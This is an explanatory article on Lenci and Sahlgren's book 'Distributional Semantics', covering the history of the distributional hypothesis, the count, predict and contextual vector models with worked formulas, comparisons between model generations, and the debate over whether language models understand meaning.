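# Distributional Semantics (2023) by Alessandro Lenci and Magnus Sahlgren

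## What is the book, and where does it trace its central idea?

Distributional semantics studies the meaning of words and other expressions through the contexts in which they occur. *Distributional Semantics* (2023) is a monograph on the subject by Alessandro Lenci and Magnus Sahlgren. Lenci is professor of linguistics at the University of Pisa and directs its Computational Linguistics Laboratory. Sahlgren is head of research for natural language understanding at the research centre AI Sweden. Cambridge University Press published the 448-page book in its series Studies in Natural Language Processing, online on 7 September 2023 and in print two weeks later.

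*How Artificial Intelligence learns to speak*, an October 2023 notice about the book from the University of Pisa, gives the example of "blimp", which it treats as an invented word. Someone who reads "I just drank some frozen blimp" takes it for a liquid, but if the blimp has been barking all night, it is an animal, most likely a dog. (Blimp is a real English word for a kind of airship, but neither sentence allows that reading.) Distributional semantic models, the computational methods that the book describes, use such clues from large collections of text, or corpora. They represent each expression as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which contexts it occurs in and how strongly it is associated with each. Vectors allow for degrees, whereas other theories of meaning tend to use symbols, such as formulas of logic, in which a word either has a feature or lacks it.

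Lenci and Sahlgren explain in the preface why they thought the field needed a book. Researchers have practised distributional semantics since the 1990s, but it became widely popular only with the rise of neural networks, and the methods have moved from counting neighbouring words to shallow networks and then to deep language models. Lenci and Sahlgren think the field grew faster than any shared understanding of its foundations. In their view, researchers keep "reinventing the wheel" and turn to the newest model without asking whether it can handle a different kind of problem or only does somewhat better on an old one. They also say that many researchers download ready-made vectors and use them with little sense of how the training settings shaped them. They think these habits lead to a "dangerous polarization" between enthusiasts and sceptics and hinder a sober assessment of what the approach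 can do. This is the judgement of two long-standing practitioners, and the preface does not support it with a survey of the field. As a remedy, they offer a common account of the theory and methods, and they say outright that they left out many variants.

Part I, on theory, covers the central hypothesis and the steps for building vectors from a corpus. Part II, on models, covers the main families of methods that give each word a single vector. Part III, on practice, covers how to evaluate the models, word meaning, phrases and sentences, and the newer language models that give a word a new vector each time it occurs. The tenth and final chapter covers the state of the field and its prospects.

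Lenci and Sahlgren describe distributional semantics as a theoretical model of meaning, a computational framework for acquiring meaning from language data, a practical method for constructing representations, and a cognitive hypothesis about how language use shapes meaning. One can accept some of these without accepting the others. For example, an engineer who wants a search engine to match "car" with "automobile" needs the method to work but doesn't need to care how people learn either word. The engineer's success would not establish the cognitive hypothesis, which is a claim about human minds.

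### The Distributional Hypothesis

All four rest on what is now called the Distributional Hypothesis, which Lenci and Sahlgren state as "Lexemes with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings". A lexeme is a word or set phrase considered as an item of vocabulary. A page later they give a graded version, in which the similarity of two lexemes' meanings is a function of the similarity of their contexts. The preface contains a more cautious claim, that such words "tend to" have similar meanings.

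In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) collects other wordings from the literature, which differ in whether they go from meaning to context or from context to meaning. Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough wrote in 1965 that words similar in meaning occur in similar contexts. A computer has only the contexts and must infer meaning from them, which works only to the extent that words with different meanings occur in different contexts. Opposites often don't. "Good" and "bad" both come before "news", and simple models cannot distinguish antonyms from synonyms. Sahlgren replies that people rate the similarity of two words quickly, without needing the notion explained, and largely agree with one another, so a broad notion of similarity has some psychological reality. Even so, a model that places "good" next to "bad" misses a difference in meaning that every speaker knows.

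The linguist Paul Garvin was one of the first to use the name "distributional semantics", in 1962, in connection with a research programme on machine translation. According to Lenci (2017), in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, the programme was inspired by the American linguist Zellig Harris. Garvin assumed that linguistic units with certain similarities of meaning also share certain similarities in their environments. He thought a machine might therefore be able to group units that occur in similar environments, and that the groups would be "of semantic interest", though he did not say that the groups were the meanings. Lenci and Sahlgren find all the essential ingredients of the field in this passage.

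### Harris, Bloomfield and the priority of form

The hypothesis comes mainly from earlier work in American structural linguistics, where its leading theorist was Harris (1909–1992). In 1951 he set out a way to identify the basic elements of a language by their positions alone. An element's environment is the other elements around it in an utterance, and its distribution is the sum of all its environments. If x and y have the same distribution relative to the other elements, the linguist treats them as one element. This looks circular, since the linguist must find the other elements by the same procedure. Lenci (2008) notes in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* that Harris addressed this by requiring the linguist to set up all the elements at once, each relative to the rest. Harris introduced the procedure for the sounds of a language and then extended it to every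 level of analysis.

Harris's best-known remarks on meaning come from his 1954 paper *Distributional Structure*. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost identical environments, with exceptions mainly in sentences that contain both words, so they count as synonyms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments. People consult and pay both, but only an oculist tests eyesight. Harris therefore said that the two words differ in meaning roughly as much as their environments differ. More generally, if A is further in meaning from B than from C, then A and B will often differ more in distribution than A and C do.

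The words "roughly" and "often" are needed because Harris himself recorded an exception. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) quotes it: a speaker can say "bumped into a pole" after a small accident or after a chance meeting with an East European. Harris later defined environment more strictly, using grammatical dependencies, in which one word acts as an operator on another. He called the operators and arguments that occur with a word significantly often its "selection". He thought selection could serve as a measure of meaning because linguists can investigate it objectively, unlike meaning itself.

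Lenci and Sahlgren trace the reason for approaching meaning indirectly to Leonard Bloomfield (1887–1949), who wanted linguistics to rest on observable data and be independent of other disciplines, especially psychology. Bloomfield observed that nothing in the forms "wolf", "fox" and "dog" shows how their meanings are related. That is a question for zoologists, whose answer linguists can neither confirm nor reject. But speakers can communicate only through signals, so any meaning that a language conveys must attach to some feature of form. Bloomfield concluded that linguists must start from forms. For instance, they must define nouns by where they occur, not as words that denote things.

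Lenci and Sahlgren dispute the common belief that the American structuralists had no interest in meaning. On their reading, Bloomfield thought meaning was too large a subject for linguistics because it drew on everything people know about the world. Harris agreed that meaning could not explain linguistic facts but reversed the explanation, as Lenci puts it in the 2008 paper, using distribution to explain the part of meaning that belongs to language. Later distributional models group Bloomfield's examples, "wolf", "fox" and "dog", by the words around them, without drawing on zoology.

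Harris also argued from a difference between linguistics and other sciences. A chemist describes molecules in words and formulas, but a linguist has to describe language in language, since even a grammar written in symbols needs a natural language to define them. On Lenci and Sahlgren's account, Harris concluded that what language carries cannot be a code for something prior to it, such as a representation in the mind, and that linguists can deal only with linguistic elements and the relations among them. They call this a strong argument against mentalism, the view that linguistics describes mental representations, but it seems weaker than that. Having to state every finding in language limits how linguists describe what they find, but it leaves open whether speakers have representations that their words encode.

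In the first chapter, Lenci and Sahlgren write that Harris never explicitly formulated the Distributional Hypothesis, although he usually gets credit for it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), for example, credits him with proposing it first, in the 1950s. His project dealt mostly with sounds and the structure of words, and he offered no distributional semantics. When he did turn to meaning, which he called a concept "of no clear definition", he made a methodological point that linguists could deal with it only through distributional analysis, if at all. He noted that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. Later researchers turned this correlation into a general principle about what similarity of meaning depends on, and built a theory of word meaning on it. Lenci and Sahlgren's distinction is fair but narrow, since Harris's 1954 remarks need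 little rewording to become the hypothesis. Sahlgren returned to Harris's programme in a 2024 article.

### Saussure's differences

Harris did not say which contexts matter or which differences of meaning they reveal. In his 2008 paper, Sahlgren called the hypothesis, as Harris's works support it, "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation". He looked for a firmer one in the work of Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913), the Swiss linguist whose posthumously published lectures founded structuralism. Harris drew more directly on Bloomfield, but Sahlgren argues that both inherited Saussure's way of thinking about meaning.

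Saussure held that there are only differences in language, so a word has a value, or *valeur*, only through its contrast with the other words of the system. Similarly, a bishop in chess is defined by how it moves. Sahlgren's example is the French "mouton" and the English "sheep". Both can refer to the same animal, but their values differ because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat and French does not.

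The differences are of two kinds, which Lenci and Sahlgren show with a small grid of phrases:

| Subject | Verb | Colour | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | adores | green | paint |
| he | likes | blue | dye |
| they | love | red | colour |

Words in the same row have a syntagmatic relation, which means they occur together in sequence. Words in the same column have a paradigmatic relation, which means a speaker chooses among them for the same place. The columns correspond to grammatical classes, and the words in the third are also related in meaning, since they are all colour terms. A text supplies only rows, but an analyst can work out the columns by seeing which words occur with the same neighbours. Lenci and Sahlgren therefore restate the hypothesis in structuralist terms: "Words sharing syntagmatic contexts have similar paradigmatic properties." In 1966 the linguist Juri Apresjan applied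 the method to adjectives, analysing them by how often they occurred in various syntactic contexts.

The choice between the two relations affects which words count as similar. Sahlgren looked for the nearest neighbours of "knife" in a ten-million-word corpus of English texts for high schools. When he compared words by the stretches of about 150 words in which they appeared, the neighbours included "cut", "blade", and Noni and Nimuk, a boy and his dog from a story in which a knife plays a key role. When he compared them by the two words on either side, the neighbours included "hammer", "shovel", "pencil" and "hat", words that could replace "knife" in a sentence. Only "spoon" appeared both times. Researchers therefore need to specify what counts as a context, because the kind of similarity a model finds depends on it.

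European structuralists also gave word meaning more attention than the Americans did. Roman Jakobson argued in 1959 that nobody could infer the meaning of "cheese" from acquaintance with cheddar or camembert without help from the verbal code. Lenci and Sahlgren add the example of "ambrosia", a word people use correctly although none of them has tasted it. This shows that people can use a word correctly without experiencing what it names, but not whether knowing other words would also be enough to understand "cheese".

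### Wittgenstein, Firth and the psychologists

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein reached a related view. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he wrote that, for a large class of cases, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". Lenci and Sahlgren read this less as a theory of meaning than as a correction of the mistaken assumption that each word names some object, physical or mental, which is its meaning. Wittgenstein had made that assumption himself in his early work. They see a close likeness between his view and Saussure's *valeur*, including the use of chess as an analogy. There is no evidence that Wittgenstein and Saussure knew each other's work.

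It is debatable how much this supports the Distributional Hypothesis. A person's use of the word "slab" on a building site includes pointing, fetching and carrying, none of which appears in a record of the neighbouring words. Lenci made a similar concession in 2008, when he called linguistic context an approximation to a wider notion of use. He said researchers adopt this approximation because computers handle text far better than they handle situations.

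The British linguist J. R. Firth (1890–1960) wrote the favourite quotation of distributional semanticists, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Lenci and Sahlgren place him under corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of recorded use, together with John Sinclair. Sinclair took up Firth's interest in collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, and studied it with computer corpora. Collocation became a standard tool of dictionary-makers, and the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff even described word senses as abstractions over clusters of uses.

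Firth treated collocation as only one of several "modes of meaning". Brunila and LaViolette show that the "company" a word keeps included, for him, much more than other words. He took the idea of a "context of situation" from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. This context includes the participants, what they do, the objects around them and the effects of what they say. His student T. F. Mitchell applied the idea to the language of buying and selling in the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, and related the texts to where people stood, what they were doing, their trades and their class origins. Harris wanted a complete account of language that did not rely on history or meaning, whereas Firth began from the social setting. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that the field adopted Firth's slogan but followed Harris in practice.

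They also found that the 1990s papers that introduced vector models mostly cited neither man. Researchers began to cite them regularly only after the neural word vectors of 2013, so part of the lineage was traced in retrospect. This is compatible with Lenci's view that the influence of Wittgenstein and Firth was indirect but strong. The history shows most clearly that several traditions reached similar ideas.

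Psychologists were also interested in context. Behaviourists studied word associations, the first word that comes to mind in response to another. In 1954 James Jenkins explained the links between words, like any learned sequence, by repetition, contiguity and reinforcement. Charles Osgood had already described meanings in 1952 as points in a space of many dimensions, although he did not take the dimensions from a corpus. The most important psychologist for the hypothesis is George Miller. Lenci recounts that in 1967 Miller saw Harris's analysis as an empirical basis for the notion of semantic similarity. In 1991 Miller and Walter Charles developed the idea into a theory of what people know when they know a word.

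Miller and Charles assumed that people learn how to use words by observing how others use them. Repeated encounters with a word leave a "contextual representation", an abstract mental structure, rather than a store of remembered sentences, that characterises the class of contexts in which the word belongs. It can include stylistic and practical conditions on use as well as grammatical ones. This idea clearly resembles Harris's, but Miller and Charles were making a claim about what goes on in speakers' heads, while Harris, as Lenci stresses in 2008, kept psychology out of linguistics and offered a procedure for linguists.

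### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Lenci used this contrast in 2008 to distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, and he and Sahlgren keep the distinction in the book. In the weak version, contexts are evidence about meaning. A word's meaning, whatever it is and wherever it comes from, constrains where the word can occur, so an analyst can infer the meaning from the occurrences. In the strong version, contexts also help produce meanings, because repeated exposure to a word in its linguistic contexts helps form the speaker's mental representation of it.

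The weak version requires a reliable correlation between similarity of context and some measure of meaning that does not itself come from contexts. Human ratings of similarity are the obvious choice, and Rubenstein and Goodenough used them in 1965 to test whether closer synonyms share a larger proportion of the words around them. Verbs provide another test. In 1993, Beth Levin sorted English verbs by the sentence patterns they allow (one can say both "she broke the vase" and "the vase broke"), then looked for the element of meaning shared by each class. Researchers later developed computational versions for English, German and Italian. Someone who believes that meanings are innate, or that they consist in reference to things, can accept all of this, because the weak version is not a claim about where meanings come from.

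A correlation is not enough to support the strong version, since the weak version predicts it too. Some of the studies Lenci cites for the strong version have this problem. Sabine Schulte im Walde and Alissa Melinger found that the words German speakers associate with a verb also tend to occur near it in text. But swimming takes place in water, which could by itself put "water" near "swim" both in books and in people's minds. Work by Luca Onnis and colleagues is stronger evidence. The English verb "cause" tends to occur with unpleasant events, and their experiments showed that such tendencies affect how people process sentences. Since good things have causes too, this expectation is easier to attribute to English usage than to the world. Arielle Borovsky and Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network that came to group words into sensible categories, which shows that such learning is possible.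 Lenci objects that their training sentences were simple and artificial, unlike the speech children hear. The most direct test would give learners new words in chosen sentences and check whether the words they come to treat as similar are the ones that shared contexts.

More recent work has not removed the need for such a test. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, hold that people store the distributional relationships between words in memory and use them to process meaning flexibly and efficiently. This goes beyond the weak version, though people could store such knowledge alongside the meanings of words without it having formed those meanings. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) treats the hypothesis as something to try out to see whether it is fruitful, and counts the success of language models as a partial vindication.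 That success supports the weak version most, because a program that learns a great deal about meaning from text alone shows how much about meaning the text contains, but is little evidence of how children learn their first words.

Lenci himself accepts the strong version only within limits. In 2008 he thought it unlikely that anyone learns "dog" or "walk" without some experience of dogs and walking, but most probable that people learn "society" and "idea" by observing how others use the words. He and Marco Baroni had also found that distributional models have trouble with ordinary properties, such as bananas being yellow. When the book appeared, he told the University of Pisa that distributional learning is "part of the way" in which children and adults learn the meanings of many words.

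## How does the book get from word counts to language models?

Lenci and Sahlgren sort distributional semantic models into three generations. Count models, which date from the 1990s, record how often words occur together. Predict models, which became dominant in the 2010s, get their vectors by training a shallow neural network to predict neighbouring words. Both are static, meaning they give each word a single vector. Contextual models use deep language models to produce a separate vector for every occurrence of a word.

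Lenci and Sahlgren keep Part II to static models and leave contextual ones until chapter 9. They do this because static models are still the best known and most widely studied, and because context-independent vectors are useful for several linguistic and cognitive tasks. For example, people can tell that a dog is more like a cat than like a car without hearing the words in a sentence, and one stable vector per word suits that kind of judgement. However, this gives most of the space to methods that engineers had largely replaced by 2023.

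### Count models

A count model starts from a co-occurrence matrix, a table of counts with a row for each word and a column for each context. A context can be a nearby word, a grammatically related word, or a whole document. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | feed | drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| cat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| car | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

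Each row is a vector, so the vector for "dog" is (8, 2). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. For "dog" and "cat" the cosine is 74 / (√68 × √82), or about 0.99. For "dog" and "car" it is 46 / (√68 × √362), or about 0.29. The cosine depends only on the directions of the vectors, so it isn't affected by "car" occurring twice as often as the others.

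Raw counts give too much weight to contexts that are common everywhere. Almost any noun occurs near "the", which says little about what the noun means. Most count models therefore replace each count with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word w and the context c, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂( #(w, c) × N / (#(w) × #(c)) )

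Here # stands for the number of occurrences and N for the total, 40 in the example. The PMI of "cat" with "feed" is log₂(9 × 40 / (10 × 18)) = 1, so they occur together twice as often as chance predicts. For "car" and "feed" it is about −3.2.

A pair of words that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity, because that is the logarithm of zero. Changing only those values to zero would be inconsistent, since two frequent words that occur together once would then score lower than two that never do. Positive PMI (PPMI) solves this by setting every negative value to zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, defend this on intuitive grounds, arguing that people easily think of "Canada" with "snow" but find it hard to come up with negative associations such as "Canada" and "desert". They note an exception for grammar, where it is informative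 that verbs hardly ever follow "the".

In the example, PPMI turns "dog" into (0.83, 0), "cat" into (1, 0) and "car" into (0, 0.79). The cosine of "dog" and "cat" is now 1, and that of "dog" and "car" is 0. These values are too extreme because the two occurrences of "dog" with "drive" no longer count. But a real matrix has thousands of columns and keeps many finer differences.

Real matrices are also mostly zeros. Many models compress them with truncated singular value decomposition (SVD), which approximates the matrix M by a product of three smaller ones:

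M ≈ U_d × Σ_d × V_dᵀ

The number d is the length of the new vectors, often 300. No other matrix of rank d approximates the original matrix with a smaller squared error. The rows of U_d × Σ_d serve as the new word vectors. Compression can bring out a similarity between two words that share few exact contexts. For example, one word may occur with "feed" and the other with "groom", two contexts that tend to go together. However, the columns no longer have names, so nobody can tell what a dimension stands for. Lenci and Sahlgren call any short, dense vector an embedding, while other researchers often reserve the term for vectors from neural networks.

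Random encoding models avoid building the large matrix. In Random Indexing, which Pentti Kanerva and colleagues introduced in 2000 and Sahlgren helped to develop, every word first gets a fixed random label, a vector of zeros with a few entries of +1 and −1. The program then reads the corpus and, each time "dog" occurs, adds the labels of the neighbouring words to the vector for "dog". Words with similar neighbours end up with similar sums, and the program can add new text at any time. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why random compression barely changes the distances between vectors. In 2008 Sahlgren, Kanerva and Anders Holst added a way to record word order by rearranging the entries of a label according to the neighbour's position.

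### Predict models

The best-known predict models are those in the software package word2vec, which came from a team at Google. One of them, Skip-Gram, learns vectors that are good at predicting the words around a given word. Computing the probability of a neighbour exactly would require a comparison with every word in the vocabulary, which can run into the millions. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier task called negative sampling, in which the model has to tell real neighbours from random words. For each real pair of a word w and a context c, training tries to increase

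log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · n)

The sum runs over k random words n, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The first term grows when the vectors of w and c point the same way, and the second grows when the vector of w points away from those of the random words. Mikolov and colleagues found five to twenty random words useful for small corpora and two to five enough for large ones. They also skipped many occurrences of very frequent words, which cut the training time from 38 to 14 minutes on a billion words of news with five random words per pair. Accuracy on an analogy test went from 59% to 60%.

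Skip-Gram never builds a table of counts, but Levy and Goldberg proved that it is closely related to the models that do. Let x be the dot product w · c for one particular pair. Over a whole corpus, the part of the objective that depends on x is

#(w, c) × log σ(x) + (k × #(w) × #(c) / N) × log σ(−x)

The first coefficient is the number of times the pair really occurs. The second is the number of times c should turn up as a random word for w. Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ = #(w, c) × N / (k × #(w) × #(c)), and therefore

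w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

The logarithms are natural, so for "cat" and "feed" with k = 1 the ideal dot product is about 0.69, which is the same PMI as before in a different unit. If the vectors are long enough, Skip-Gram factorises a PMI matrix shifted by a constant. At realistic lengths it can only approximate that matrix, and it gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs, whereas SVD weights errors in all cells equally.

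The title of the book's section 6.4, "Count or Predict?", is a real question because the two generations of models look very different but use nearly the same information. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, SVD vectors did at least as well as Skip-Gram on word similarity, but Skip-Gram did better on analogies. They suspected this was because Skip-Gram gives more weight to frequent word pairs.

Mikolov and colleagues also recognised that word vectors don't capture word order, and that the meaning of "Air Canada" can't be derived by combining "Canada" and "air". So they found phrases whose words occur together unusually often and treated each phrase as a single word. This helps with names, but not with words that have several senses.

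### Contextual models

A static vector for "bat" has to cover both the animal and the club. Contextual models avoid this, and they do so as a by-product of predicting words. GPT predicts the next word from all the earlier ones, so the probability it gives to a whole text is a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To predict the next word after "The bat hung upside down in the", a good model must use "hung upside down" to rate "cave" as more likely than "stadium". BERT instead fills in masked words using the text on both sides, as in "The ___ hung upside down in the cave". Neither task needs human labels, because the text contains the answers.

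Both models are Transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. Each word enters the network with a static vector and information about its position. In every layer, the network computes three new vectors from each word's current one: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of word i with the key of each word j, and the results determine how much of each value goes into the updated vector of word i:

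aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

new vector of word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the keys, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer runs several such operations side by side and processes their combined output further before passing it on. In "he swung the bat", the vector for "bat" can therefore include information from "swung". In "the bat flew out of the cave", BERT can also use "flew" and "cave", but GPT cannot, because its attention covers only earlier words. GPT's vector for "bat" is the same in every sentence that starts with "the bat", so the vectors for later words have to reflect which meaning is intended.

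Lenci and Sahlgren (2023) discuss these vectors in the ninth chapter, *Distributional Semantics beyond the Lexicon*, together with older ways of combining word vectors into phrases and sentences. This grouping makes sense because both concern what happens to a word's meaning when it is used with other words.

Researchers have measured how much a word's vector changes with its context. Kawin Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), found that a single static vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, in any layer of BERT, GPT-2 or the earlier model ELMo. Later measurements indicate that much of the change reflects wording and position as well as sense. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), compared the vectors of the same word across sentences. In the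 language model LLaMA2, the average angle between them was about 60 degrees when the word changed its sense, 57 degrees when the researchers only shuffled the words in the sentence, and 41 degrees when they paraphrased it.

### How the generations compare

In Chapter 7, Lenci and Sahlgren test the models on a common set of tasks. They credit Patrick Jeuniaux, Amaru Cuba Gyllensten and Martina Miliani with work on the experiments, and the five published a comparison of all three generations in 2022. They trained 44 static models on the same 3.9 billion words of web text and Wikipedia, varying the method, the type of context and the length of the vectors. They used 25 datasets to test the vectors directly, for example by using them to identify synonyms, comparing their cosines with human ratings of similarity, or sorting words into categories. They used another eight to test how well the vectors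 served as input to other programs, such as one that classifies film reviews.

No model was best overall. The predict models did best on average, but GloVe (a count model inspired by neural ones), SVD and plain PPMI scored almost as well, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. SVD did significantly worse than the predict models mainly on analogies and when other programs used the vectors as input. The team concluded that the superiority of predict models was "more apparent than real". Random Indexing, Sahlgren's own line of work, finished near the bottom, along with models that used documents as contexts. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of context, and longer vectors helped only Random Indexing.

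To compare BERT with these static models, the team needed one vector per word, so they averaged BERT's vectors for each word over up to ten sentences. The best static models beat these averages on most datasets, sometimes by as much as 20 points. On a set of analogies from Google, static vectors scored 76% and BERT 66%. BERT was clearly ahead only on SimLex-999, a test of strict similarity in which "car" should be close to "automobile" but not to "road". On that test, the cosines between its vectors had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings.

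Earlier researchers had reported the opposite. Ethayarajh found that static vectors extracted from BERT often outperformed GloVe and another static model, FastText. Lenci, Sahlgren and their colleagues replied that such studies had used poorly tuned static models. This is plausible, since their own BERT scores matched or exceeded the earlier ones. But their comparison covers only one contextual model, and it tests words in isolation, so a model built to use context has none to use. Averaging may also be a poor way to extract a word's vector. In *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025), static vectors beat vectors derived from BERT models in 10 of 14 analogy categories, but extracting the vectors by a more elaborate method than averaging brought a Hungarian BERT close to the static models.

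The 2022 team also compared the models using Representational Similarity Analysis, a technique from neuroscience. For each model they computed the cosine between every two words in a sample of 1,000, then checked whether two models ranked the pairs alike. The average correlation across 27 models was only 0.15. It was 0.44 for the 1,000 most frequent words and 0.17 for rare ones. Models with similar test scores can thus arrange most of the vocabulary quite differently, so a conclusion drawn from a word's neighbours in one model may not hold in another.

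### Newer models

These results are dated, because BERT is from 2018. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven newer text embedding models. The best, from Cohere, reached a correlation of 0.69 on SimLex-999, compared with published scores of 0.37 to 0.48 for purely static models. The gap was much smaller on MEN, a test of looser relatedness between words, at 0.86 against 0.81.

The newer models needed prompts to reach their scores. Ranjan put a short prompt such as "meaning:" before each word, because models trained mainly on sentences can fail on a bare word. With a prompt, voyage-3's correlation rose from −0.07 to 0.59. Ranjan reported the best result from several prompts for each model and test, which inflates the scores somewhat. The comparison also doesn't isolate what a model can learn from distribution alone, because some models of this type train on sentence pairs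 that people have labelled for meaning, and the companies don't disclose their methods. Numberbatch, a static model that adds a database of human knowledge, scored 0.64 on SimLex-999, so extra information of this kind can account for a large gain without any sensitivity to context.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that static vectors also contain much of the factual information, such as the location of a city, that researchers have extracted from the internal states of language models. Those researchers had taken their results as a sign that the models represent the world. Vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people and places that share a name, matched one language model on geographical coordinates and another on year of death.

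The generations still arrange words differently. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that the relations between words are far more similar among language models than between language models and word2vec or GloVe. Scrambling the context makes the language models less similar to one another, especially in the deeper layers, so their similarity depends on coherent text as well as vocabulary.

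### Opposites and analogies

Opposites such as "good" and "bad", which share most of their contexts, remain difficult. Lenci and Sahlgren call antonymy the "paradox of simultaneous difference and similarity" in their index. Some of the remedies listed there add knowledge from outside the corpus. Counterfitting, for example, uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move the vectors of synonyms together and those of antonyms apart.

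Models that take context into account still have this problem. Mahajan and colleagues replaced one word in a sentence with its antonym, had a language model paraphrase the original sentence, and measured how far each change moved the sentence's vector. In all seven models they tested, the sentence with the antonym was closer to the original than the paraphrases were. In LLaMA3, the average angle from the original was 17 degrees for the antonym sentences and 27 degrees for the paraphrases. They suspect that changing a single word has little effect on the vector when everything else overlaps. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes the same weakness in BERT-type vectors as a reason to be cautious about using them to grade the output of AI systems.

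Analogies once seemed to show that vectors encode many relations in a simple way. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a point closer to "Paris" than to any other word. To complete "a is to b as c is to what?", this offset method looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + c. The search excludes the three given words, which makes the task easier, because when a and b have similar vectors, b − a is small and the nearest word may well be c itself.

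The method works for far fewer relations than the famous examples suggest. The 2022 comparison included BATS, a collection of analogies that covers a wider range of relations than the Google set. The best static scores were 43% for inflections and word formation, 16% for semantic relations, and 6% for relations like the one between "dog" and "animal". BERT scored 52% on inflections and word formation, but only 11% on semantic relations.

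Larger models do not reliably improve results either. Mahajan and colleagues tried several methods on BATS, including the offset method and LRCos. LRCos learns from other examples what kind of word the answer should be, such as a capital city, and then looks for a word of that kind close to c.

| Model | Offset method | LRCos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ADA-002 | 41% | 38% |
| Google PaLM2 Gecko | 40% | 53% |
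| GloVe | 35% | 49% |
| word2vec | 32% | 46% |
| Sentence-BERT | 24% | 49% |
| LLaMA2 | 14% | 13% |
| LLaMA3 | 5% | 5% |

The LLaMA models may have the knowledge despite their low scores, because the test used their vectors for single words without a prompt, and Ranjan's results show how much a prompt can matter. GloVe, word2vec and Sentence-BERT all did much better with LRCos than with the offset method, so their vectors contain information about these relations that simple subtraction doesn't recover.

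## Does the book hold that language models understand meaning?

Lenci and Sahlgren discuss this question in a section of their last chapter called "Are We Climbing the Right Hill?" The phrase comes from a 2020 paper in which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubted that language models' rising test scores were leading to understanding. The index entries for the section include the symbol grounding problem (how symbols come to be connected to what they stand for), the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) and the "singleton fallacy", an error Sahlgren had accused Bender and Koller of making. The index also lists ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and LaMDA, a Google model that one of the company's engineers declared sentient in 2022.

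The detailed arguments below come from papers that Lenci and Sahlgren wrote separately. Their views differ too much for either's to be taken as the book's position. However, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), which Lenci co-wrote, cites the book among works arguing that many distributional models lack the building blocks of complex semantic structures. This is a reservation about how much the models represent, and it doesn't go as far as claiming that they understand nothing.

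### The octopus and the grounding objection

Bender and Koller imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on the messages between two people. It has never seen their world, but it learns the statistical patterns of their English so well that it can answer in place of one of them. When the other person asks how to make a weapon out of sticks to fend off a bear, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that it never understood the earlier messages either, and that those exchanges worked only because the human reader supplied the meaning. The story is a variant of John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese gives fluent Chinese answers by following a rule book.

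A definition underlies the story. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents behind them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs of an expression and its intent. Understanding an expression means recovering its intent. A model trained only on text is given expressions but never intents, so by this definition it cannot learn which pairs are in M.

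In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object that the bear episode confuses a lack of expertise with a lack of senses. They asked their colleagues the same question, and the suggestions included "Throw the sticks at the bear" and "Do bears really live on islands?" By Bender and Koller's standard, they joke, none of these people understands language. They add that the octopus could have replied that it had no idea. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not refute the principle. Bender and Koller would say the octopus failed to understand even if its advice had been excellent, because it could not connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

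Sahlgren and Carlsson also argue against the principle. If intents affect what people say, as they must for communication to work, then they leave traces in the text that a model can learn. Harris had earlier given the same reason for studying distribution in place of meaning. The argument shows that text carries information about intents, but not that a model can always identify them from it, since different intents can leave the same traces.

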